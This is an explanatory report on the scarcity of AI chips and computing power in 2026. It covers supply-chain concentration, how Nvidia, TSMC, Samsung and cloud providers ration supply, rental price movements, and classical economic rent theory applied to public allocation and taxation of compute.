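# Public allocation and licensing of scarce AI chips and computing power

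## What is scarce in AI computing, and who controls it?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, processors built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Few firms can make these chips and new factories take years to build, so AI companies have for some time wanted more of them than they can get. Governments have taken a growing interest in who gets them. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips, public programmes provide researchers with computing time, and some proposals would require a licence for the largest training runs.

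Public allocation or licensing has to apply to a specific resource, such as wafers, finished chips or hours of computing time. Different companies and countries control these resources, which do not all run short at the same time.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own AI accelerators, using specialised software from a small set of suppliers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration across the whole industry, Akimitsu (2026) reports that three firms hold 74 percent of the market for this software.

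Nvidia is by far the largest designer of AI chips, though the size of its lead depends on what is counted. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia's chips accounted for about half of the units and over 66 percent of the computing capacity. Akimitsu cites analysts who put Nvidia's share at 86 percent. That figure is probably higher because Google and Amazon have kept most of their own chips for their own data centres, so a count of chips sold on the open market would leave them out.

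Most chip designers own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips designed by others, and the foundry prints the circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Printing the finest features requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the think tank Center for a New American Security. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls cut off its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

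A finished wafer yields many logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. Each die needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, which manufacturers make by stacking ordinary memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one accelerator. TSMC's CoWoS, the dominant method, places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections between them. TSMC also does about 90 percent of this packaging.

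Servers full of accelerators go into data centres. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling and other overheads roughly double the power the building needs per chip. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 63 percent of the revenue from renting out cloud infrastructure of all kinds.

The main bottleneck in AI computing has changed several times. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the limit. By May 2026, CNAS judged both memory and advanced logic wafers to be in very short supply, after two years in which the most common complaint had been about electricity for data centres. At any given time, one component, or the electricity to run the finished chips, is scarcer than the rest, and increasing the supply of anything else adds little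 computing power.

The components also differ in which buyers lose supply when AI companies buy more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together bought over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Smartphones, PCs and networking equipment used the rest of the logic. An AI company that wanted more logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, while one that wanted more packaging had to take it from another AI company. High-bandwidth memory also needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, so making more of it leaves less standard memory for phones and laptops. These differences give a rough indication of which buyers would lose supply if a government gave a chip order priority.

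### How concentrated is each step?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The maximum is 10,000, when one firm has the whole market, and a hundred firms with one percent each give 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, so a market with an index of 3,800 is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal firms. United States merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

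Akimitsu applies the index to each layer, with all values as of July 2026. The chip and cloud figures rest on 2025 market shares.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
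| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Market concentration rises along the supply chain from the finished model back towards the machinery. The packaging figure is 90 squared because Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small firms that the data do not list separately, so the figures are underestimates.

How concentrated chipmaking appears depends on which chips are counted. Akimitsu gives no firm-level index for foundries, but market shares allow a rough calculation. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists the next largest as Samsung with 5.9 percent, China's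 SMIC with 5.4, UMC with 3.9 and GlobalFoundries with 3.2. The squares of these shares add up to about 5,350, nearly all of it from TSMC. But that market includes cheap chips for televisions and power supplies. For leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced processes in commercial use, TSMC's share of about 90 percent puts the index above 8,000. The narrower figure is the relevant one here because a buyer of accelerators cannot use a television chip instead.

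Akimitsu, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, warns against inferring market power directly from the index. A firm with a high share may be unable to raise its price if rivals can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. It may also have won its share by being better. Easy entry is the least plausible of these in this industry. Powerful customers are more plausible, since the three memory makers sell nearly all their high-bandwidth memory to four chip designers. But major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which suggests that they are not in the stronger bargaining position.

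The model figure at the top of the table is the weakest because it comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models. Akimitsu labels it a proxy. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. OpenRouter's users therefore do not seem representative of the paying market as a whole. The cloud figure is also an imperfect proxy, though less so, because it measures revenue from all cloud services, not accelerators.

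A high index at some step can hurt buyers through higher prices or a cut-off in supply, and the input's share of total cost determines which matters more. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a one percent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ percent. Memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators by the end of 2025, so a 10 percent rise in memory prices adds nearly 7 percent to the cost of the components. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a price rise would matter little, but losing access to it would hurt buyers. China produces about 99 percent of the primary supply, which gives an index of 9,804. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

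Akimitsu concludes that competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated layers, because the dominant firm or state is usually outside their jurisdiction. The remaining options are export controls and subsidies for new capacity.

### Stock, flow and use

The stock of compute is every accelerator already installed, and the flow is what manufacturers add in a quarter or a year. Analysts usually measure both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 model) that could do the same number of low-precision operations per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

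Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold surge in 2023. It also estimates that total installed capacity tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the capacity in place at the end of that year had been added within it. A rule on new sales alone, applied at the start of 2025, would have covered most of the world's compute by December. If growth slowed, the same rule would take years to reach as far. Rules on installed capacity, such as limits on who may rent time on existing machines, take effect at once, but they only move capacity between users.

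Epoch AI found that leading chip designs stop being used to train the largest models a median of about 3.9 years after release, though they remain useful for other work.

Developers split their compute between research and development, which includes training new models, and inference, which is running finished models for users. The same chips can generally do both. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce released models. A licence for large training runs would therefore cover only part of a developer's chip use, while a limit on chip purchases would affect all of it.

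In an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim points out that inference peaks when users are awake, while training runs around the clock. A public body could in principle allocate computing power for one without the other, for instance by giving scientists training time at night. But it could not easily tell from a count of chips whether they were being used for training or inference.

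H100-equivalents are a cruder measure for inference than for training, because serving a model depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for both, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of Google's holding to the company's own TPUs.

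OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. The Chip Users explorer estimates that OpenAI used the most computing power at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90 percent range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rankings also become outdated quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total capacity nine months earlier.

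Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* quotes an older estimate of 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union, but it covered only AI supercomputers, so the difference does not necessarily mean that China's share has shrunk. Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

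An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a firm from a second and used by a firm from a third. American firms often build data centres abroad, and Chinese firms can rent computing capacity outside China. A permit to ship a chip controls where the chip goes, but it controls who uses the chip only if it also covers rental.

### Price, rationing and public allocation

Suppose a supplier has 100 accelerators and buyers want 150 at today's price. The supplier could raise the price to the market-clearing level, at which buyers want exactly 100. If the price stays at today's level, 50 requests go unmet and something other than price has to determine who gets the chips. Economists call this rationing, and it can take the form of a queue, equal shares, or a preference for existing customers. Private firms ration too. When heavy use strained Anthropic's capacity in spring 2026, the company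 tightened usage limits at peak hours, and Heim thought AI companies preferred such limits to higher prices.

Public allocation means that a public body decides who receives chips or computing time. It often involves rationing, but the government can still charge recipients the full price.

Compute lends itself to this more than the other ingredients of AI do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons. Large clusters are easy to detect, a supplier can physically withhold a chip, anyone can measure computing power, and few firms make the hardware. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. The same paper warns of threats to privacy, of evasion, and of too much power gathering in the hands of whoever does the allocating. Governments have four main tools:

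- A priority order is a government order that a supplier must fill before its other orders.
- A public computing programme gives selected users, usually researchers, computing time that the state owns, buys or subsidises.
- An export licence is government permission to ship controlled chips to a foreign buyer.
- A training licence, which some have proposed but governments do not generally require, would be permission to run a training job above a stated amount of compute.

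## How do sellers decide who gets chips and computing time today?

For most of 2026, chip designers, foundries, cloud companies and AI laboratories had more requests than they could meet. Many raised prices, but few raised them enough to eliminate the excess. Sellers also used queues, track records, deposits, quotas and usage caps to decide which requests to meet.

### Nvidia's queue

Chen (2026) reported that Nvidia could meet only about 70 percent of customer demand at the end of August 2026. Even the company's own research teams had run short of GPUs that spring, according to Goldman (2026).

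In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the company chooses among its customers. Customers first work out a forecast with Nvidia, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The forecast does not secure them any chips until they place a purchase order. Nvidia then serves customers in the order they placed their purchase orders, but if a customer's data centre is not ready, Nvidia may serve another customer first to keep its output moving. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and never changes a price it has quoted, however high demand goes. Fortune (2024) reported a similar assurance from him in February 2024 that Nvidia allocated fairly.

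This is the seller's own account, and customers cannot check it because they do not see the order book. The readiness exception also leaves Nvidia some discretion, since it judges who is ready. Patel suggested that Nvidia deliberately steers chips to smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to ensure they survive. Huang rejected this, but said in the same interview that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and agreed to backstop it for up to $6.3 billion. Both of Huang's statements can be true, because Nvidia can finance a customer without moving it up the queue. But the money helps a small cloud company place a large order early, and under first in, first out, earlier orders are filled first.

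Nvidia's sales have grown faster among smaller buyers than among the largest cloud companies, but the figures don't show whether Nvidia favoured the smaller buyers or they simply ordered more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 71 percent in a year. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, up 195 percent. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, from late November 2026, reports that Huang has always kept a close eye on how the company divides chips among its cloud customers. He would have less reason to do so if Nvidia strictly filled orders in turn.

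### Foundry bookings and Samsung's quotas

Nvidia itself has to queue for other firms' manufacturing capacity. By the start of February 2026, customers had booked all of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity through 2026–2027, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). By July they had also booked all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to the end of the year, with lead times running into 2027, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). Customers also reserved the entire output of a TSMC plant in Arizona before construction began, according to a press report reposted in SemiWiki's *Samsung secures Tesla, NVIDIA orders as TSMC faces AI-driven demand surge*. The plant is due to start mass production in 2030.

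When orders exceed capacity, TSMC appears to favour the customers it knows. Sohail's *TSMC Can't Keep Up With AI Demand* reported in June that only long-term customers such as Apple were getting priority for 3-nanometre wafers, and SamMobile (2026) reported in August that TSMC was putting its largest clients first. Both are trade-press accounts, but they fit what Huang told Patel about Nvidia's position. Nvidia and TSMC have done business for almost 30 years without a legal contract, which gives Nvidia a standing that a newcomer cannot buy. Huang described the terms as "rough justice" that sometimes favours one side and sometimes the other.

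Large buyers also secure supply by committing money years ahead. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion by late October, and Tom's Hardware reports that multi-year memory agreements account for most of the latest increase. Some of the money pays for new production lines. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor, billions more in investment at its rival SPIL, and a plan at the substrate maker Kinsus to increase the capacity reserved for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Patel asked Huang whether these bookings were Nvidia's real protection against competitors, who might design a good accelerator but be unable to get memory for it. Huang agreed that the bookings were hard for anyone else to match. He said suppliers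 invest on Nvidia's word because they know it can sell whatever they make.

In July, AI Central reported that Samsung, the other large foundry for advanced chips, had capped orders on some processes and was serving existing customers first. None of the other trade press cited here mentions the cap, but there is good evidence of the capacity pressure behind it. TrendForce (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Samsung's 4-nanometre line in Pyeongtaek reached full use in late 2025. Samsung also raised its foundry prices by up to 15 percent, with the steepest increases for Chinese customers, according to The Next Web's *Samsung hiked foundry prices up to 15%, with China paying the steepest*. A seller can therefore ration and raise its prices at the same time, so a price increase does not show that the queue has gone.

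### Cloud contracts and usage limits

Start-ups could once rent a cluster of AI chips from Amazon without a long commitment. By October 2026, cloud providers were demanding multi-year contracts, with upfront payments often as high as 30 percent and sometimes a guarantor, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

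Terms like these favour buyers with access to capital. A start-up willing to pay double the hourly rate for two months loses to a company that can sign for three years. In 2025, one start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract, so Y Combinator set up a cluster for its own companies. Other venture-capital firms now reserve clusters and rent them to the start-ups they fund, or guarantee the start-ups' contracts. Start-ups without such backers sometimes sign with providers that have poor security or weak infrastructure. Signed deals can also fail. The start-up Arcee lost both funding and promised capacity when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule.

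Companies that sell finished AI services ration their users more directly. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had peak-hour limits on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, OpenAI had daily limits for Plus subscribers, and Google had cut free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand. On 20 April GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions to its programming assistant, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times as *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Closing subscriptions protects existing subscribers but disadvantages newcomers, much as Samsung's quota does.

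Even very large customers cannot always buy all the computing power they want. AI Central reports that Google told Meta in March 2026 that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and scam detection. The shortfall disrupted several internal projects, and Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens, the small units of text by which AI services meter use. Google and Meta are rivals, but Google's own purchases suggest a shortage rather than foreclosure, the use of control over an essential input to deny it to competitors. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, which it would be unlikely to do if it had spare capacity.

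### Inside the laboratories

Teams within firms also compete for computing power, and managers usually allocate it without charging a price. The Wall Street Journal report describes bitter arguments at Google over which projects deserve it. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal allocation process and moves computing power to projects he thinks important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, had complained that long-term research got too little. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

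OpenAI made a similar choice between products in March 2026, when it closed its video generator Sora partly to free computing power for other work. Meta debated whether to give chips to Anthropic and decided against it for the time being. Decisions like these are hard to see from outside, which matters for public allocation because a government that gives a company more chips does not decide which of the company's teams will use them.

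### Why not simply charge more?

A seller that leaves orders unfilled instead of raising its price appears to give up revenue. Huang says Nvidia does this because customers plan years ahead and need a supplier they can rely on. A cloud company orders the building, power supply and cooling long before the chips arrive, and a price increase at that point would make every later project riskier. Some of Nvidia's largest customers also have their own chips. Google sells time on its TPUs and Microsoft has designed its own processor, so Nvidia could lose orders for years if it charged a high price today.

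As the market leader, Nvidia can also gain customers from scarcity without raising its prices. In remarks reported by Tom's Hardware, Huang argued that companies short of land and power cannot risk filling their data centres with the wrong equipment, and therefore choose the safest supplier. Nvidia's prices are not low, however, since it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of the goods sold.

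Fear of regulators may also help keep Nvidia's prices down, though Huang did not mention it. European Union competition law lets authorities treat a dominant firm's unfairly high prices as an abuse. American law is more permissive, but a sudden price rise by a firm with most of the market would still invite political attention. Although this motive is plausible, nobody has produced direct evidence that it restrains Nvidia.

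Another reason sellers don't raise prices until demand matches supply is that orders exaggerate demand during a shortage. Customers who expect to receive only part of what they ask for will ask for more, or place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras. A seller who priced chips to match all these orders would charge too much, and would have to cut the price once the duplicates disappeared. It can do better by checking whether orders are real. Nvidia does this partly by asking customers about their forecasts and data-centre readiness, and cloud companies do it partly by requiring deposits.

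Even if Nvidia holds its price down, the AI developers who rent its chips may get none of the benefit, because cloud companies buy the chips at Nvidia's price and rent them out at whatever the market will pay. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rents for the B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction. The extra rent went to the cloud companies that had obtained an allocation of chips.

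### Over-ordering and hoarding

Suppose a seller has 100 chips and fills the same share of every order. If two buyers each need 75 chips and order that many, each receives 50. If one doubles its order to 150, orders total 225 and the seller fills 44 percent of each, so that buyer gets 67 chips and the other gets 33. Both buyers therefore have a reason to inflate their orders. If both double them, each gets 50 chips again, and the seller has orders for 300 chips when the buyers need 150.

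Inflated orders make shortage figures hard to interpret. Nvidia's 70 percent, for example, is the share of customers' stated demand that it can supply. If a fifth of that demand were duplicated or precautionary, Nvidia would be meeting 87.5 percent of the real need. No public data show how much of the demand is inflated.

There is better evidence that buyers hoard computing time. The Wall Street Journal report found companies signing contracts for more capacity than they needed, to avoid running short, and start-ups reselling capacity after their products failed to take off. Buyers may do this out of caution rather than greed. Zach Bratun-Glennon, an investor at Gradient Ventures, pointed out that a start-up that buys too little limits its growth and annoys its users, though buying too much can bankrupt it.

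Nearly all of these rules favor large buyers, who can order early, put up deposits, finance a supplier's new line, point to a long purchase history and survive a wrong guess about demand. Small buyers lose out even when they would pay more per chip-hour, and some do pay more. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters in late November 2026 from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, which only brought small customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google had been getting.

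### Rental prices and the first signs of a surplus

Rents for older chips rose for most of 2026, although they normally fall as better chips arrive. Renting an H100 cost about 30 percent more in early May than in November 2025, and by October the price of a one-year contract was 60 percent higher than a year earlier. The exact price is less certain than the increase. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

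The market for newer chips weakened in November. On 30 November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". The figures below for Nvidia's Blackwell chips come from a summary of that article in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, from IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* and from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

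| Period in 2026 | What buyers rented | Change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–24 November | B200, on demand | down 8.8% | NOWnews |
| November | B300 and GB300, on contract | down 10% on the month | IBTimes UK |
| Week to 28 November | B200 | up 4.7%, to $9.52 an hour | EconoTimes |
| Week to 28 November | B300 | down 5.7%, to $10.85 an hour | EconoTimes |

Rents in individual deals fell more. One executive at a company that runs AI models for others said that multi-year rents on some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who heads Featherless AI, had just signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20 percent below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy, and some AI companies were trying to find others to take over capacity they had already leased.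 Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease of about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, a later Hopper chip.

The wave of resale could mean that buyers booked too much during the shortage, but other explanations also fit. Nvidia began shipping its newer Rubin chips in volume in the autumn, which makes a long lease on Blackwell chips less attractive, and SpaceX is in a hurry to fill short leases before its own new chips arrive next year. Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for computing through 2029, so its decision on the H200s looks more like a move to better hardware than a cutback.

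The fall in rents also seems to be uneven. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in early December that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networking. He rents out computing power, so he has an interest in saying this, though he was also publicly seeking to rent GB300 systems that were already running. Most computing time is sold under private long-term contracts that no index records. S&P Global Energy started publishing daily assessments of GPU rental prices around the beginning of December because differences between providers, chip generations and contract terms make prices hard to compare.

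There was little sign of slack upstream by the autumn. TSMC said on 15 October that demand for CoWoS remained strong (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), and Nvidia forecast in November that its revenue would grow another 12 percent the following quarter. Rents could fall for a while before foundries noticed, because customers placed today's wafer orders long ago. $203 billion of Nvidia's supply commitments fall due in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. If rents keep falling, the buyers that booked furthest ahead will have the most to lose.

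## What happens to price and output when an input's supply is fixed?

In many markets, a price rise as steep as the one in chip rents in 2026 would increase supply within months, but foundries could add few chips. Economists worked out much of the theory of goods whose quantity barely responds to price in nineteenth-century debates about farmland.

### Supply elasticity and economic rent

Supply elasticity measures how strongly sellers respond to a change in price:

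supply elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

If a 10 percent price rise leads sellers to offer 5 percent more, the elasticity of supply is 0.5. If they offer no more, the elasticity is zero and supply is fixed. An elasticity means little unless the time period is stated. The textbook chapter *The Elasticity of Supply* gives the example of well-aged Scotch whisky, which distillers need at least ten years to supply more of when its price rises. The chapter also says that supply tends to be less elastic when an industry already buys a large share of the total supply of its inputs. Designers of AI accelerators already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Advanced logic should be easier to expand, since they buy only a small share of it.

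Economic rent is whatever the owner of an input receives beyond what it takes to keep that input in use. For a machine that already exists:

rent = (price − running cost) × quantity

Running cost covers things like electricity, repairs and staff. It leaves out what the owner paid for the machine, because switching it off would not bring that money back.

The idea goes back to the English economist David Ricardo, who in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) defined the rent of land as payment for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". He excluded what a tenant pays for drains, fences and barns, which is a return on the landlord's spending. He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same outlay. While there is plenty of the best land, nobody pays rent. Once the population grows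 and farmers have to plough the second grade, a farmer will give up to 10 quarters for the best land, since he ends up with 90 either way. When they plough the third grade as well, rent rises to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second.

The price of corn has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, where farmers pay no rent. So rent does not make corn expensive; in Ricardo's words, "a rent is paid because corn is high". He argued that if landlords gave up all their rent, corn would cost the same and some farmers would "live like gentlemen". Cloud companies that buy chips from Nvidia below the market price are in much the same position as those farmers.

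### An example with 100 units

Suppose computing capacity is fixed at 100 units this year, and each unit costs 20 to run. Demand is P = 300 − 2Q, where P is the price at which buyers take Q units.

Buyers take all 100 units when the price is 300 − 200 = 100. At a higher price some units would sit idle, and their owners would cut the price, since any price above 20 is better than leaving them idle. At a lower price buyers would want more than 100 units and would bid the price up. The price therefore settles at 100, and the owners' rent is (100 − 20) × 100 = 8,000.

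Now suppose the government charges the owners a tax of 50 on each unit they rent out. An owner then needs 70 to make running a unit worthwhile, which is still less than the price of 100, so all 100 units stay in use. The price stays at 100 because the same buyers are competing for the same number of units. If all the owners tried to pass on the tax by charging 150, they would rent out only 75 units, and the owners of the other 25 would lower their prices to find customers. Output would fall only if the tax exceeded 80.

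A price ceiling of 60 doesn't change output either, because owners still net 40 on each unit. But at that price buyers want (300 − 60) ÷ 2 = 120 units, 20 more than are produced, so someone has to decide which requests go unmet.

| | Price to buyers | Output | Units buyers want | Owners' rent | Tax revenue | Buyers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
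| Tax of 50 a unit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Price ceiling of 60 | 60 | 100 | 120 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

The last three columns add up to 8,000 in every row, so the tax and the ceiling only change who gets the rent. The ceiling can still reduce the total value buyers get from the units, though. At a price of 100, the buyers who get units value them at 200 on average. If a lottery picked 100 winners from the 120 buyers who want a unit at 60, the average would be 180, and the units would yield 18,000 of value instead of 20,000. Resale would recover the loss, and the extra money would go to the lottery winners.

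These results assume that many owners compete. A single owner could rent out only 70 units at 160 each and earn 140 on each, or 9,800 in total, compared with 8,000 from using all 100. Output could then change even though capacity is fixed. The tax of 50 would lead the owner to cut back further, to about 57 units rented at about 185. The ceiling of 60 would bring all 100 units into use, since the owner would gain nothing by holding any back. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for this to matter in principle, but with TSMC's order books full in 2026, there was no sign of a seller keeping finished lines idle.

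### Who receives the rent

When supply is truly fixed and the owners do not withhold any of it, private ownership creates no more of the input, and whoever owns it receives the rent. If the government owned the 100 units and rented them out at the market price, buyers would still pay 100 per unit and use all 100 units, and the 8,000 in rent would go to the treasury. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, described landowners as drawing an income from "something which neither they nor any one else have produced".

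A single buyer can easily overlook that supply is fixed, because it can still get more by paying more. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a shower of meteoric stones, harder than diamonds and very useful to industry, which people gathered up all at once and could never find again. Any one manufacturer could have almost as many as he was willing to pay for, but only by taking them from other manufacturers. An AI company that outbids a rival for existing computing time likewise takes that time from the rival.

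The best-known policy proposal based on this came from the American journalist Henry George, who in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) proposed that the state tax away the whole rent of land and abolish every other tax. In a chapter called *The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*, he argued that taxes raise prices by raising the cost of production, which reduces supply. Nobody produces land, so a tax on its rent cannot reduce the supply, and the landowner cannot pass it on. If a government taxes buildings, however, builders stop work until rents are high enough to cover the tax as well as a normal profit. George told a story about Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, whose tax on date trees led farmers to cut them down, while a tax twice as large on the land had no such effect.

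George rejected having the state take over all land and lease it to the highest bidders, partly because this would require more officials and risk "favoritism, collusion, and corruption". He preferred to leave owners their titles and tax away the rent.

The core of George's argument has held up well. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz have endorsed a land tax, as Schwartz notes in *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. But introducing one would be hard on current owners. In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet, a self-described Georgist, gives the example of a plot that sells for $10,000 and leases for $500 a year. A tax of $500 a year would push the sale price towards zero, so someone who bought the plot the year before would lose nearly all of the $10,000. The tax also requires an assessor to separate the value of the bare land from the value of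 the buildings on it. A vacant lot next door offers a comparison for land, but chips have no equivalent because they are entirely manufactured.

### Use and upkeep

Ownership can still change how much people get out of a fixed input. A field has the same area whoever owns it, but its yield depends on whether the farmer drains it, manures it and lets it rest.

George accepted this and argued that security was what mattered. In a chapter titled *Private Property in Land Inconsistent with the Best Use of Land*, he wrote that people will build on land they do not own if they can be sure of keeping what they build. He pointed out that most of the buildings in London stood on leased ground, and that fine privately owned buildings stood on a lot in central San Francisco whose ground rent went to the city's school fund. He also blamed private ownership for idle land, because owners kept city lots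 vacant while they waited for a higher price. George was a campaigner who chose cases that suited his argument, and they show only that land can be used well by people who do not own it.

More careful evidence comes from southern Ghana, where lineage leaders allocate farmland according to political influence and perceived need. Goldstein and Udry (2008), *The Profits of Power*, followed about 240 married couples there for two years. Farmers restore the soil mainly by leaving it fallow. Soil scientists recommend six to eight years, but the median fallow was four, because a farmer who rests a plot may lose it to someone else. The yearly risk of losing a fallow plot ranged from about 20 percent for men who held a local office and farmed their own lineage's land to over 40 percent for women without an office who farmed land from outside their lineage.

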